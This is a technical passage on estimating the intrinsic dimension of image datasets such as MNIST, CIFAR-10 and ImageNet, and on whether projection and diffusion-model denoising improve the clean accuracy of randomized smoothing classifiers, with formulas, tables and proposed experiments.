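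$$(m-1)\log k+(k-1)\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{T_j}{T_m},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat k=\left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{T_m}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Levina and Bickel published this maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) derives it in the same way. If the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 8, 9 and 10, the estimate is 6.1. If they lie at 9.5, 9.8 and 10, it is 28. The second estimate is higher because the distances are more nearly equal, as they are between a point and its neighbours in high dimension.

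In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the estimator to the standard image sets. They averaged $1/\hat k$ over the images and inverted the result.

| Neighbours used | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 26 | 43 |
| Ambient dimension | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |

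Every estimate is below 2% of the ambient dimension. If these estimates are accurate, CIFAR-10 is in the range where the subspace argument helps most.

### Why these estimates may be too low

The estimator assumes that the data are evenly spread over the neighbourhood it uses, which is reasonable only if the neighbourhood is small. If $n$ points fill a $k$-dimensional ball of radius $R$, the nearest one to the centre is typically at a distance of about $Rn^{-1/k}$. With 50,000 images and $k=26$, that is $0.66R$, so even the nearest neighbour is most of the way to the edge of the data. It would take about $10^{26}$ images to bring the nearest neighbour within $R/10$.

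Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on images whose dimension they could limit. They generated 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 input numbers into a picture, and set all but a few of the inputs to zero. The number of free inputs is an upper limit on the dimension of the pictures. With 20 neighbours, they got these estimates.

| Free inputs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
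|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimates are too high at low dimensions and level off at about 32. Some of the levelling off could be real, since several inputs may change the picture in the same way. But Schulte and Rügamer found a similar problem when they drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension. As the dimension rose, the estimates fell further below it, whatever number of neighbours they used. An estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 is close to where the basenji estimates levelled off, so the true dimension could be 100.

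A second test by Pope and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added one draw of noise with a known number of dimensions to each CIFAR-10 image, then estimated the dataset's dimension again. With 256-dimensional noise, the estimate from five neighbours rose only from 21 to 28, and with 2,560-dimensional noise it reached 197. They attributed the gap between the estimates and the noise dimension to a lack of samples.

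Other distance-based estimators disagree too widely to settle the dimension of CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues got 7 from a method that measures distances along a graph of neighbours, 11 from one that uses only the two nearest neighbours, and 96 from one that corrects for curvature and uneven density. They preferred the maximum-likelihood figures because the other three methods were far off on basenji pictures with ten free inputs. That is a fair reason to distrust those three at $k=10$, but it doesn't show that maximum likelihood is accurate at $k=100$.

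Schulte and Rügamer also object to comparing estimates with each other. Each layer of an ordinary neural network can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and they prove that such a map can't raise the dimension of the data. Yet estimates for the data inside a network typically rise over the early layers, even for images from a single ImageNet class. The bias therefore varies enough that the estimates can rank two sets of data in the wrong order. One possible reason is that a layer can stretch directions in which the data hardly varied before, so that they start to affect the distances between neighbours.

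The mathematical definition of dimension uses the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods, so a direction in which images vary by 0.01 counts as much as one in which they vary by 10. Noise of 0.25 hides the smaller variation but barely affects the larger one. An estimator that misses small variations may therefore still be right for smoothing, unless those variations distinguish the classes.

### Dimension from diffusion models

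A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. In the process it learns the *score*, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. This is the density of the inputs that noise-augmented training uses, and the way it changes with the noise level contains the dimension. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the normal part of the noise contributes a factor $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-(d-k)/2}$ to the density at a clean point $x$. For small $\sigma$ this gives

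$$\log p_\sigma(x)\approx(k-d)\log\sigma+\text{constant},$$

so the slope against $\log\sigma$ is $k-d$. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, show how to calculate this slope from the score of a single trained diffusion model.

This approach is sensitive to small errors because $k$ is a small difference between two large numbers. For $d=3072$ and $k=30$, the slope is −3042, and a 1% error in it changes the estimate by about 30. Kamkari and colleagues report that their estimates for natural images depend on the architecture of the diffusion model. They recommend using the estimates to compare the complexity of images, and for that purpose the estimates agree well with the images' compressed file sizes.

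Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use the direction of the score instead. Close to the manifold, the score points straight back towards it. They make $4d$ slightly noisy copies of one image (12,288 for an image the size of those in CIFAR-10) and count how many independent directions the copies' scores span. These directions are normal to the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is $k$.

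The method did well on data whose dimension was known. For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 inside a 100-dimensional space, it estimated 11 and 51. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it estimated 1, whereas a linear method estimated 98. These cases are easier than photographs because a diffusion model can learn the score of a sphere almost perfectly.

Diffusion-based estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension are far above the neighbour-based range of 7 to 13. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the older maximum-likelihood figures as severe underestimates. With $k=152$, about 19% of the noise's squared length is tangent to the manifold, compared with less than 2% for $k=13$.

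No one knows the true dimension of MNIST, so the diffusion-based figures could be too high. But if the estimate for CIFAR-10 were also ten times too low, $k$ would be about 260. In the earlier example of a ball of radius 10 with evenly spread data, noise training and the vote together already destroyed 99.9% of the ball at $k=100$.

Recent work has questioned the estimators more than it has replaced the 2021 figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) avoids estimating the dimension of natural images because this is difficult to do directly. Its experiment uses generated pictures with a chosen dimension of 10 or 100. Diffusion models learned the 10-dimensional pictures better at every training-set size from 1,000 to 10,000. Pope and colleagues found that classifiers needed more training images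 when the generated pictures had more free inputs, while enlarging the pictures made little difference. Both experiments show that networks benefit from low-dimensional data, but they don't show that photographs are low-dimensional.

### One manifold or several

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for images. A handwritten 1 varies mainly in slant and thickness, while an 8 can vary in many more ways. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that image data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimension, roughly one for each class.

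Brown and colleagues tested whether classes are disconnected using image generators that apply a continuous function to random noise. Such a generator can't produce two disconnected sets of images without also producing some images in between. If classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should do better than one generator for all of them, even with the same total computation. They compared the generators by FID score, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Using a separate generator for each class lowered the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random instead of by class made the score worse on both datasets, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

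The random split does not rule out another explanation. Images in one class vary less than a random tenth of the dataset, and a less varied set is easier to model whether or not gaps separate it from the rest. The results also differ between datasets. On CIFAR-100, separate generators were much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the random split scored slightly better than the split by class.

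To test the second half of the hypothesis, they ran the maximum-likelihood estimator on each class separately. In every dataset they tried except SVHN, the dimension estimates varied widely between classes, and much more than between random subsamples of one class. This is evidence against a single manifold of constant dimension for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the estimator's bias grows with dimension, which distorts the size of the differences. They also found that classes with higher estimates are harder to classify.

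In randomized smoothing, the amount of tangent noise depends on the manifold's dimension. At $\sigma=0.25$, the diffusion-based dimension estimates for MNIST imply tangent noise of length 2.0 for a 1 and 3.1 for a 9.

The objection to the manifold picture is stronger for text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a point in space, and its vocabulary is finite. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a finite or countable set of points has dimension zero, and prove that a language model's internal representations have dimension zero at every layer. They argue that the result doesn't usefully carry over to images, because images, unlike tokens, can change smoothly into one another. Stored images are strictly speaking also a finite set, but neighbouring brightness levels are only 0.004 apart, too close to distinguish under noise of 0.25.

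### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known measurements of class separation. It measures distance in the maximum norm, the largest difference in any single pixel value. In this norm, images from different classes of the standard datasets are separated by more than twice the largest perturbation that researchers usually allow in an attack, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets.

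For CIFAR-10, the usual limit in that norm is 8 brightness steps, or 0.031, so images from different classes differ by more than 0.063 in at least one pixel value. A difference of 0.063 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.063 if only one value differs, and 3.5 if all 3,072 differ by that much. The result therefore doesn't show whether the classes are far apart compared with Gaussian noise.

Any such measurement also overstates how far apart the underlying classes are, because a new image can reduce the smallest distance between two classes but never increase it. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found no standard way to measure separation on real datasets. They add that lowering the dimension of data tends to reduce separation, because it leaves fewer features to tell samples apart.

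Smoothing certificates give lower bounds on the Euclidean distance between some images of different classes. If a smoothed classifier assigns two images different classes, with certified radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, the images must be at least $r_1+r_2$ apart, because its prediction is constant within each ball and so the balls can't overlap. In the 2019 results from Cohen and colleagues, 22% of CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.0 when $\sigma=0.50$. Any two of these from different classes are therefore at least 2.0 apart. However, these are the easiest images, and the bound doesn't apply to the other 78%.

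The next table gives the noise to compare such distances with, for CIFAR-10 and three of its published dimension estimates.

| Noise level σ | Tangent noise, k = 7 | Tangent noise, k = 26 | Tangent noise, k = 96 | Total noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 27.7 |
| 1.00 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 55.4 |

For ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$ and $k=43$, the tangent noise has length 1.6 and the total noise 97.

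Neither length is the exact distance at which noise starts to confuse two images. By the earlier calculation, a separation somewhat above $\sigma\sqrt{8\ln N}$ is enough to avoid confusion with $N$ rival points. A CIFAR-10 training image has 45,000 rivals in other classes, so this distance is about 2.3 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 9.3 at $\sigma=1.00$. There are far more possible images than training images, so a safe distance for the whole distribution could be larger.

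### Two explanations for the same benefit

Some training noise always helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so Pal and Sulam place images in the small-separation regime, where training noise can fill the gaps between regions of one class. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't imply this conclusion. They also note that the curves of error against $\alpha$, once the $\alpha$ axis is rescaled, resemble those from their randomly placed discs when the discs are close together. This is weak support, because any process in which a little noise helps and a lot hurts produces a curve of that shape.

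Whether a gap between classes counts as small depends on the noise it is compared with. The ball construction, in which training noise only does harm, requires gaps wider than the radius of the noise. At $\sigma=0.25$, that radius is 13.9 in the full space of CIFAR-10 images, but 1.3 for data on a flat 26-dimensional manifold. A gap of 5 would therefore fall in the small-separation regime by the first measure and the large-separation regime by the second.

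Class separation is also different from the interference distance, which is measured between separate regions of the same class rather than between classes. Two classes that meet at a single flat boundary have no separation, yet there is no gap for training noise to fill. Still, if images from different classes are always at least $s$ apart, and images of another class lie in the gap between two regions of the same class, then the gap is at least $2s$ wide. A good Euclidean measurement of class separation could therefore rule out the small-separation regime, but not confirm it.

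Well-separated classes on a manifold can produce the same benefit from noise training. Suppose two equally common classes occupy two small patches of a low-dimensional subspace, 10 apart, inside the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. As a crude model of a real network, take a classifier that is correct at any point whose distance from the subspace is at most 1.1 times the typical length of its training noise, and that returns class 0 at any point farther out. When the noise level in the vote is $\beta=0.25$, the noisy copies lie about 13.9 from the subspace. If the training noise level $\alpha$ is below about 0.22, nearly all of the copies are too far out to be classified correctly, so the smoothed classifier always returns class 0 and its error is 50%. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.24, the error is zero.

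Noise training helps a lot in this example, and the best $\alpha$ doesn't have to equal $\beta$. Pal and Sulam observed both on real images, but here each class has a single region, and the classes are 40 standard deviations of the noise apart. The benefit comes entirely from training the network to classify points away from the data.

The accuracies of individual classes somewhat favour this second explanation. When training noise fills a gap, one class gains accuracy at the expense of the class in the gap. But in the CIFAR-10 results from Mohapatra and colleagues at $\sigma=0.25$, noise training raised the accuracy of both the worst class and the best, though these may not be the same classes with and without noise training. Improvement at both ends looks more like the result of the network learning to handle noise. Gaps could still be filling at the same time, with a much larger general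 gain hiding the losses.

One could distinguish the two explanations by smoothing a network trained on clean images with tangent noise only, then with normal noise only, keeping the same standard deviation in every direction. Tangent noise alone should lower the accuracy if narrow gaps between classes cause the failure, and normal noise alone should lower it if the cause is that the network wasn't trained on points away from the data. The normal noise is much longer, so a third run should restrict it to $k$ randomly chosen normal directions to match the length of the tangent noise. If tangent noise lowered the accuracy much more than normal noise of equal length, that would be good evidence that the classes are close together along the manifold.

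The experiment requires knowing which directions are tangent to the manifold. For photographs, these would have to come from a diffusion model, with all the uncertainty described above. Generated pictures avoid this problem because small changes to the generator's inputs move a picture along the manifold by construction. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish generated basenjis from generated beagles, using between 16 and 128 free inputs to the generator. Training two more networks on such pictures, one with noise tangent to the manifold and one with noise normal to it, would show which part of the noise produces the benefit.

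## Whether methods that use the manifold recover clean accuracy

Removing the noise normal to the data manifold doesn't require knowing the intrinsic dimension of photographs. Engineers have tried projecting the noisy image onto a subspace that holds most of the data, and running it through a denoiser before classifying it. If this noise is what makes the vote fail, both methods should give much better clean accuracy than smoothing a network trained only on clean images.

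The prediction is weaker for comparisons with a noise-trained network. In the flat-subspace calculation, a perfect learner trained on noise already ignores noise normal to the subspace, so removing that noise beforehand would change nothing. Any gain over noise training must therefore come either from real networks falling short of that ideal or from something unrelated to the manifold.

### Projecting onto a subspace

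Pfrommer and colleagues build their subspace from principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the training images vary most. They keep 450 of the 3072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, whose images have the same size. With the $p$ chosen directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the image's $p$ coordinates, $U^{\mathsf T}x$.
2. Make many copies of these coordinates and add Gaussian noise of level $\beta$ to each copy.
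3. Turn each noisy copy back into an image and classify it, using a network fine-tuned to cope with the slight damage that projection does.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

Adding noise to all 3072 pixel values and then projecting would give the same vote, because $U^{\mathsf T}V$ is Gaussian noise of level $\beta$ in $p$ dimensions. The method is therefore ordinary smoothing with a base classifier that first projects its input.

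If the vote certifies a radius $R$ among the $p$ coordinates, no change $\delta$ with $\|U^{\mathsf T}\delta\|\le R$ can alter the answer. These changes form a cylinder in image space that has a $p$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ as its cross-section and extends without limit in the other $d-p$ directions.

To compare this region with an ordinary ball, Pfrommer and colleagues measure the volume of the part that lies inside the cube of possible images. They centre the cube at zero and let $t$ be the smallest value that the largest pixel value (ignoring signs) can take when $x$ moves only in the discarded directions. The volume is then at least

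$$\frac{\pi^{p/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}\,R^p\,(1-2R-2t)^{d-p}.$$

The first two factors multiply to give the volume of the ball, and the last bounds the volume of the slice of the cube along the discarded directions. With 2622 discarded directions, the last factor falls so quickly as $R$ grows that a smaller radius can give a better bound. The best radius is never above $p/2d$, or 0.073 for CIFAR-10, even when the vote certifies a larger one.

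The median certified volume on CIFAR-10 was $10^{-3175}$ with projection and $10^{-4377}$ with ordinary smoothing. The ratio is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 in each of the 3072 dimensions. On SVHN the volumes were $10^{-1578}$ with projection and $10^{-4280}$ with ordinary smoothing, a factor of 7.6 per dimension.

Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 87.8% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 91.4% on SVHN. The projection erases detail as well as noise. At $\beta=0.25$, it cuts the length of the noise from 13.9 to 5.3, but any benefit from this was too small to make up for the lost detail. The certified radii in the projected space were also similar to those of ordinary smoothing, which suggests that the votes didn't become much more decisive.

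This is roughly the result expected from the subspace argument if noise-trained networks are already insensitive to most random noise in the discarded directions. But they aren't completely insensitive to those directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked both classifiers with perturbations almost entirely in the discarded directions. As the attack grew from 8 to 32 brightness steps, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell from 76% to 59%, while that of the projected classifier stayed at 79%.

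A 450-dimensional subspace is also only a rough approximation of a manifold. If CIFAR-10 had an intrinsic dimension of 26, then 424 of the 450 directions the projection keeps would still be normal to the manifold at any given image. A fixed linear projection can't remove the noise in those directions, because they change from image to image.

### What an ideal denoiser returns

A denoiser can adapt to each image. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoising network $D$ in front of a classifier trained on clean images and smooth the two together. In the simplest version, they train $D$ to minimize the squared distance between its output and the original image. Let $Z=X+V$ be the noisy image and $m(z)$ the average of $X$ given $Z=z$. For any output $D(z)$,

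$$\mathbb E\big[\|D(z)-X\|^2\mid Z=z\big]=\|D(z)-m(z)\|^2+\mathbb E\big[\|X-m(z)\|^2\mid Z=z\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on $D$, so the ideal denoiser returns $m(z)$, the average of all the clean images that could have produced $z$, weighted by how likely each is:

$$m(z)=\frac{\int x\,\varphi_\beta(z-x)\,d\mu(x)}{\int\varphi_\beta(z-x)\,d\mu(x)}.$$

The exact formula for noise training uses the same weights, but it averages the labels of the candidate images instead of the images themselves. If the data lie in a flat subspace, the factor for the noise perpendicular to the subspace cancels here too, and the denoised image lies in the subspace.

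Averaging images can give a different classifier from averaging labels, even when there is no normal noise. In the earlier example of three equal clusters at −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 1 and 0, a perfect noise-trained learner misclassifies the middle cluster at $\alpha=\beta=0.7$, for a clean error of 33%. If we instead run each noisy copy through the ideal denoiser and give it the label of the nearest cluster, the combined classifier returns class 1 between −0.63 and 0.63. It then labels 63% of the middle cluster's noisy copies correctly and 71% of the outer clusters', so the majority vote is right for all three clusters and the clean error is zero.

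On noisy inputs, the denoiser errs 31.5% of the time and the noise-trained learner errs 30.4% of the time. The denoiser does better only after the vote. All the noise that matters in this example points along the line that contains the data, so better clean accuracy with a denoiser is not in itself evidence that noise normal to the manifold caused the original loss.

A classifier trained on sharp images may also misclassify the average image. If several quite different photographs could have produced $z$, their average is a blur that may not look like any of them. Salman and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction instead of the pixels.

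### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model. During training, a diffusion model receives images at many noise levels, indexed by a time step $t$, in the form

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ increases. Dividing by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives the clean image plus noise of level $\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$. To match smoothing noise $\beta$, one therefore finds the step at which

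$$\beta^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t},$$

multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and gives it to the model. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise. Smoothing noise of 0.25 on the usual scale is then 0.5, and the matching step has $a_t=0.8$.

The model predicts the noise $\varepsilon$, and subtracting this prediction gives an estimate of the clean image in a single pass. Because the model learns by minimizing squared error, the estimate approximates the average $m(z)$. The classifier then labels the estimate, and the vote proceeds as usual.

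The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single base classifier, and the noise enters before either of them.

The table compares the early results. The four rows from Salman and colleagues use the same classifier architecture on each dataset, while Carlini and colleagues use much larger classifiers. Noise levels may differ between rows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
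|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, no denoiser | 77% | 45% | 70% | 52% |
| Neither noise training nor denoiser | 9% | 3% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained without access to the classifier | 68% | 20% | 56% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained with access to the classifier | 62% | 41% | 60% | 33% |
| Diffusion model as denoiser | 88.1% | 63.0% | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The 2020 denoisers helped networks trained on clean images classify noisy ones, but did worse than noise training, which Salman and colleagues treat as an upper limit for their method. In 2022, diffusion-denoised smoothing scored well above that limit. On ImageNet, its clean accuracies were 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% at noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, compared with 67%, 57% and 44% for the noise-trained networks of 2019.

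Some accuracy is still lost. Without noise, the ImageNet classifier gets 88.6% of images right and the CIFAR-10 classifier gets 97.9%. At a noise level of 1.00, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy falls to 49.5%, hardly better than noise training achieved in 2019.

Some results from 2025 are higher, but they come from small samples. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia and colleagues, reports clean accuracies on ImageNet of 79% at noise 0.50 and 68% at 1.00, each measured on 100 images with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests a multi-step method on 250 ImageNet images at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0, and one version had higher clean accuracy than the 2022 approach. Raising the number of votes from one to five lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy.

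### The error a denoiser leaves behind

Denoised images differ from the clean images on which the classifier trained. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift and trace it to errors in the predicted noise. If the model predicts $\hat\varepsilon$ when the true noise is $\varepsilon$, the denoised image is

$$\hat x=x+\beta\,(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon).$$

In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised images differed more from the clean ones as the noise level increased, both in Euclidean distance and on a measure of how different the images look.

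A better denoiser could remove only part of this shift, because a noisy image doesn't determine the clean one. For data in a flat subspace of dimension $k$, projecting onto the subspace leaves the tangent noise, which has a typical length of $\beta\sqrt k$. The ideal denoiser does at least as well, but it can't do much better when the data are spread widely compared with the noise.

Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore adapt the classifier instead. Carlini and colleagues had already added random noise to images, denoised them, and fine-tuned classifiers on the results. Hedayatnia and colleagues first adjust the noise to increase the classifier's error after denoising, usually in a single step, and then train on the resulting image.

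The correction mostly enlarged certified radii. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.50$, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 46.6%, from 42.8% with fine-tuning on random noise. Its effect on clean accuracy was inconsistent, with changes of −2.6, +2.4 and −1.6 points at noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. With 500 test images, none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance.

### Keeping only the noisy copies in a permitted set

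One could also try to use the manifold by discarding noisy copies that land too far from it and voting among the rest. Khilji and colleagues study when a vote of this kind can still have a certificate. Their results depend on the shape of the permitted set:

- If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the ordinary formula remains valid with shares counted among the retained copies. The cube of possible images is convex, but a curved manifold is not.
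- For arbitrary sets, those shares alone guarantee no positive radius. A valid certificate has to use the share of all copies that are both retained and assigned to the class.
- For some non-convex sets, a proven limit on the spread of the retained noise allows larger radii than that general certificate.

For example, suppose a filter discards 90% of the copies, and the leading class gets 90% of those that remain. That class has 9% of all copies, and its rival has 1%. The general certificate gives a radius of $0.49\beta$, but applying the ordinary formula to the 90% share would wrongly give $1.28\beta$.

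Filtering reduced certified accuracy in their experiments. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the same ten classes, ordinary smoothing correctly certified 948 images at radius 0.2. With a non-convex filter chosen on training images, the best certificate covered 892 images and the general certificate covered 725. On CIFAR-10, keeping only copies on which the network was more than 90% confident lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 39.2% to 32.0%.

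The theorems are about certificates and don't imply any gain in clean accuracy. Filtering noisy copies by distance from the manifold also wouldn't work in practice, because with $d=3072$ and $k=30$, fewer than one copy in $10^{420}$ has a noise component normal to the manifold that is at most half its usual length. Projection and denoising avoid this problem by moving every copy toward the manifold instead of discarding the distant ones.

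### Comparisons with the same classifier

The large gains of 2022 came with larger models and more data. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier. For CIFAR-10, they used an 87-million-parameter vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image dataset.

A fairer comparison is possible on CIFAR-10 with the 110-layer residual network, which has about 1.7 million parameters. Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images in 2019, and Hedayatnia and colleagues used the same architecture to classify images denoised by a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy. The figures with a denoiser come from only 500 images, so their margins of error are about 4 percentage points.

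| Noise level σ | Noise training, no denoiser | Denoiser, classifier trained on clean images | Denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | Denoiser, fine-tuned on adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 76.4% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 62.0% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 38.6% | 61.6% | 60.0% |

Putting a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier trained on clean images did no better than noise training at $\sigma=0.25$, and did worse at $\sigma=1.00$. Gains appeared only after the classifier was fine-tuned on denoised images, reaching 7 points at $\sigma=0.50$ and 15 at $\sigma=1.00$. This fine-tuning is a form of noise-augmented training, because the denoiser and classifier together learn from noisy images with their original labels, although the denoiser stays fixed.

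Changing the classifier while keeping the same diffusion model affected clean accuracy more than adding the denoiser did. At $\sigma=0.50$ and without fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 62.0% with the 110-layer network, 65.8% with a wide residual network of 36 million parameters trained only on CIFAR-10, and 77.0% with the vision transformer. So the transformer's 11-point advantage over noise training at this noise level came from the classifier and its extra training data.

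The gains after fine-tuning are harder to attribute to other causes. The 110-layer classifier probably also trained only on CIFAR-10, and if so, extra images can't explain them. But the denoiser adds 50 million parameters to a network of 1.7 million, and its training differs from ordinary noise training in another important way.

Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured how well the same transformer classified the denoised images. At $\sigma=0.50$, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Much of the denoiser's advantage therefore comes from training at many noise levels, which an ordinary classifier could also do. These results are also further evidence that matching the training noise exactly to the smoothing noise isn't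 necessarily best.

The experiment most favourable to the manifold explanation changes only how the diffusion model removes the noise. A single pass gives an approximate average image, whereas a deterministic 18-step procedure gives a sharper one. At $\sigma=1.00$, switching to the 18-step procedure raised the wide residual network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but raised the transformer's by only 3 points. The models and images were the same for both procedures, so the residual network, which was trained on the narrower dataset, apparently benefits more from inputs that look like its training images. These accuracies were measured on denoised images without a vote, and the 18 steps require 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

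Hedayatnia and colleagues compared methods using the same small network on MNIST, where denoising might be expected to work best because handwritten digits vary in fewer ways than photographs. At $\sigma=0.50$, clean accuracy was 97.4% with noise training and 94.2% with a denoiser and no fine-tuning. At $\sigma=1.00$, it was 77.0% with noise training and 93.8% with the denoiser, but two other training methods without a denoiser reached 95.0% and 95.5%. The 77.0% therefore reflects that particular noise-trained network more than any need to remove normal noise.

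A direct test on CIFAR-10 would train one network of about 52 million parameters, the combined size of the denoiser and the 110-layer classifier, on the same images at many noise levels. If it matched the fine-tuned system, size and varied training noise would be enough to explain the gain. Repeating the test on generated images could test the manifold's role, because the experimenter can choose how many inputs control each image. If noise perpendicular to the manifold is harmless once a denoiser has removed it, accuracy should fall as the number of inputs rises but change little as the images get larger.
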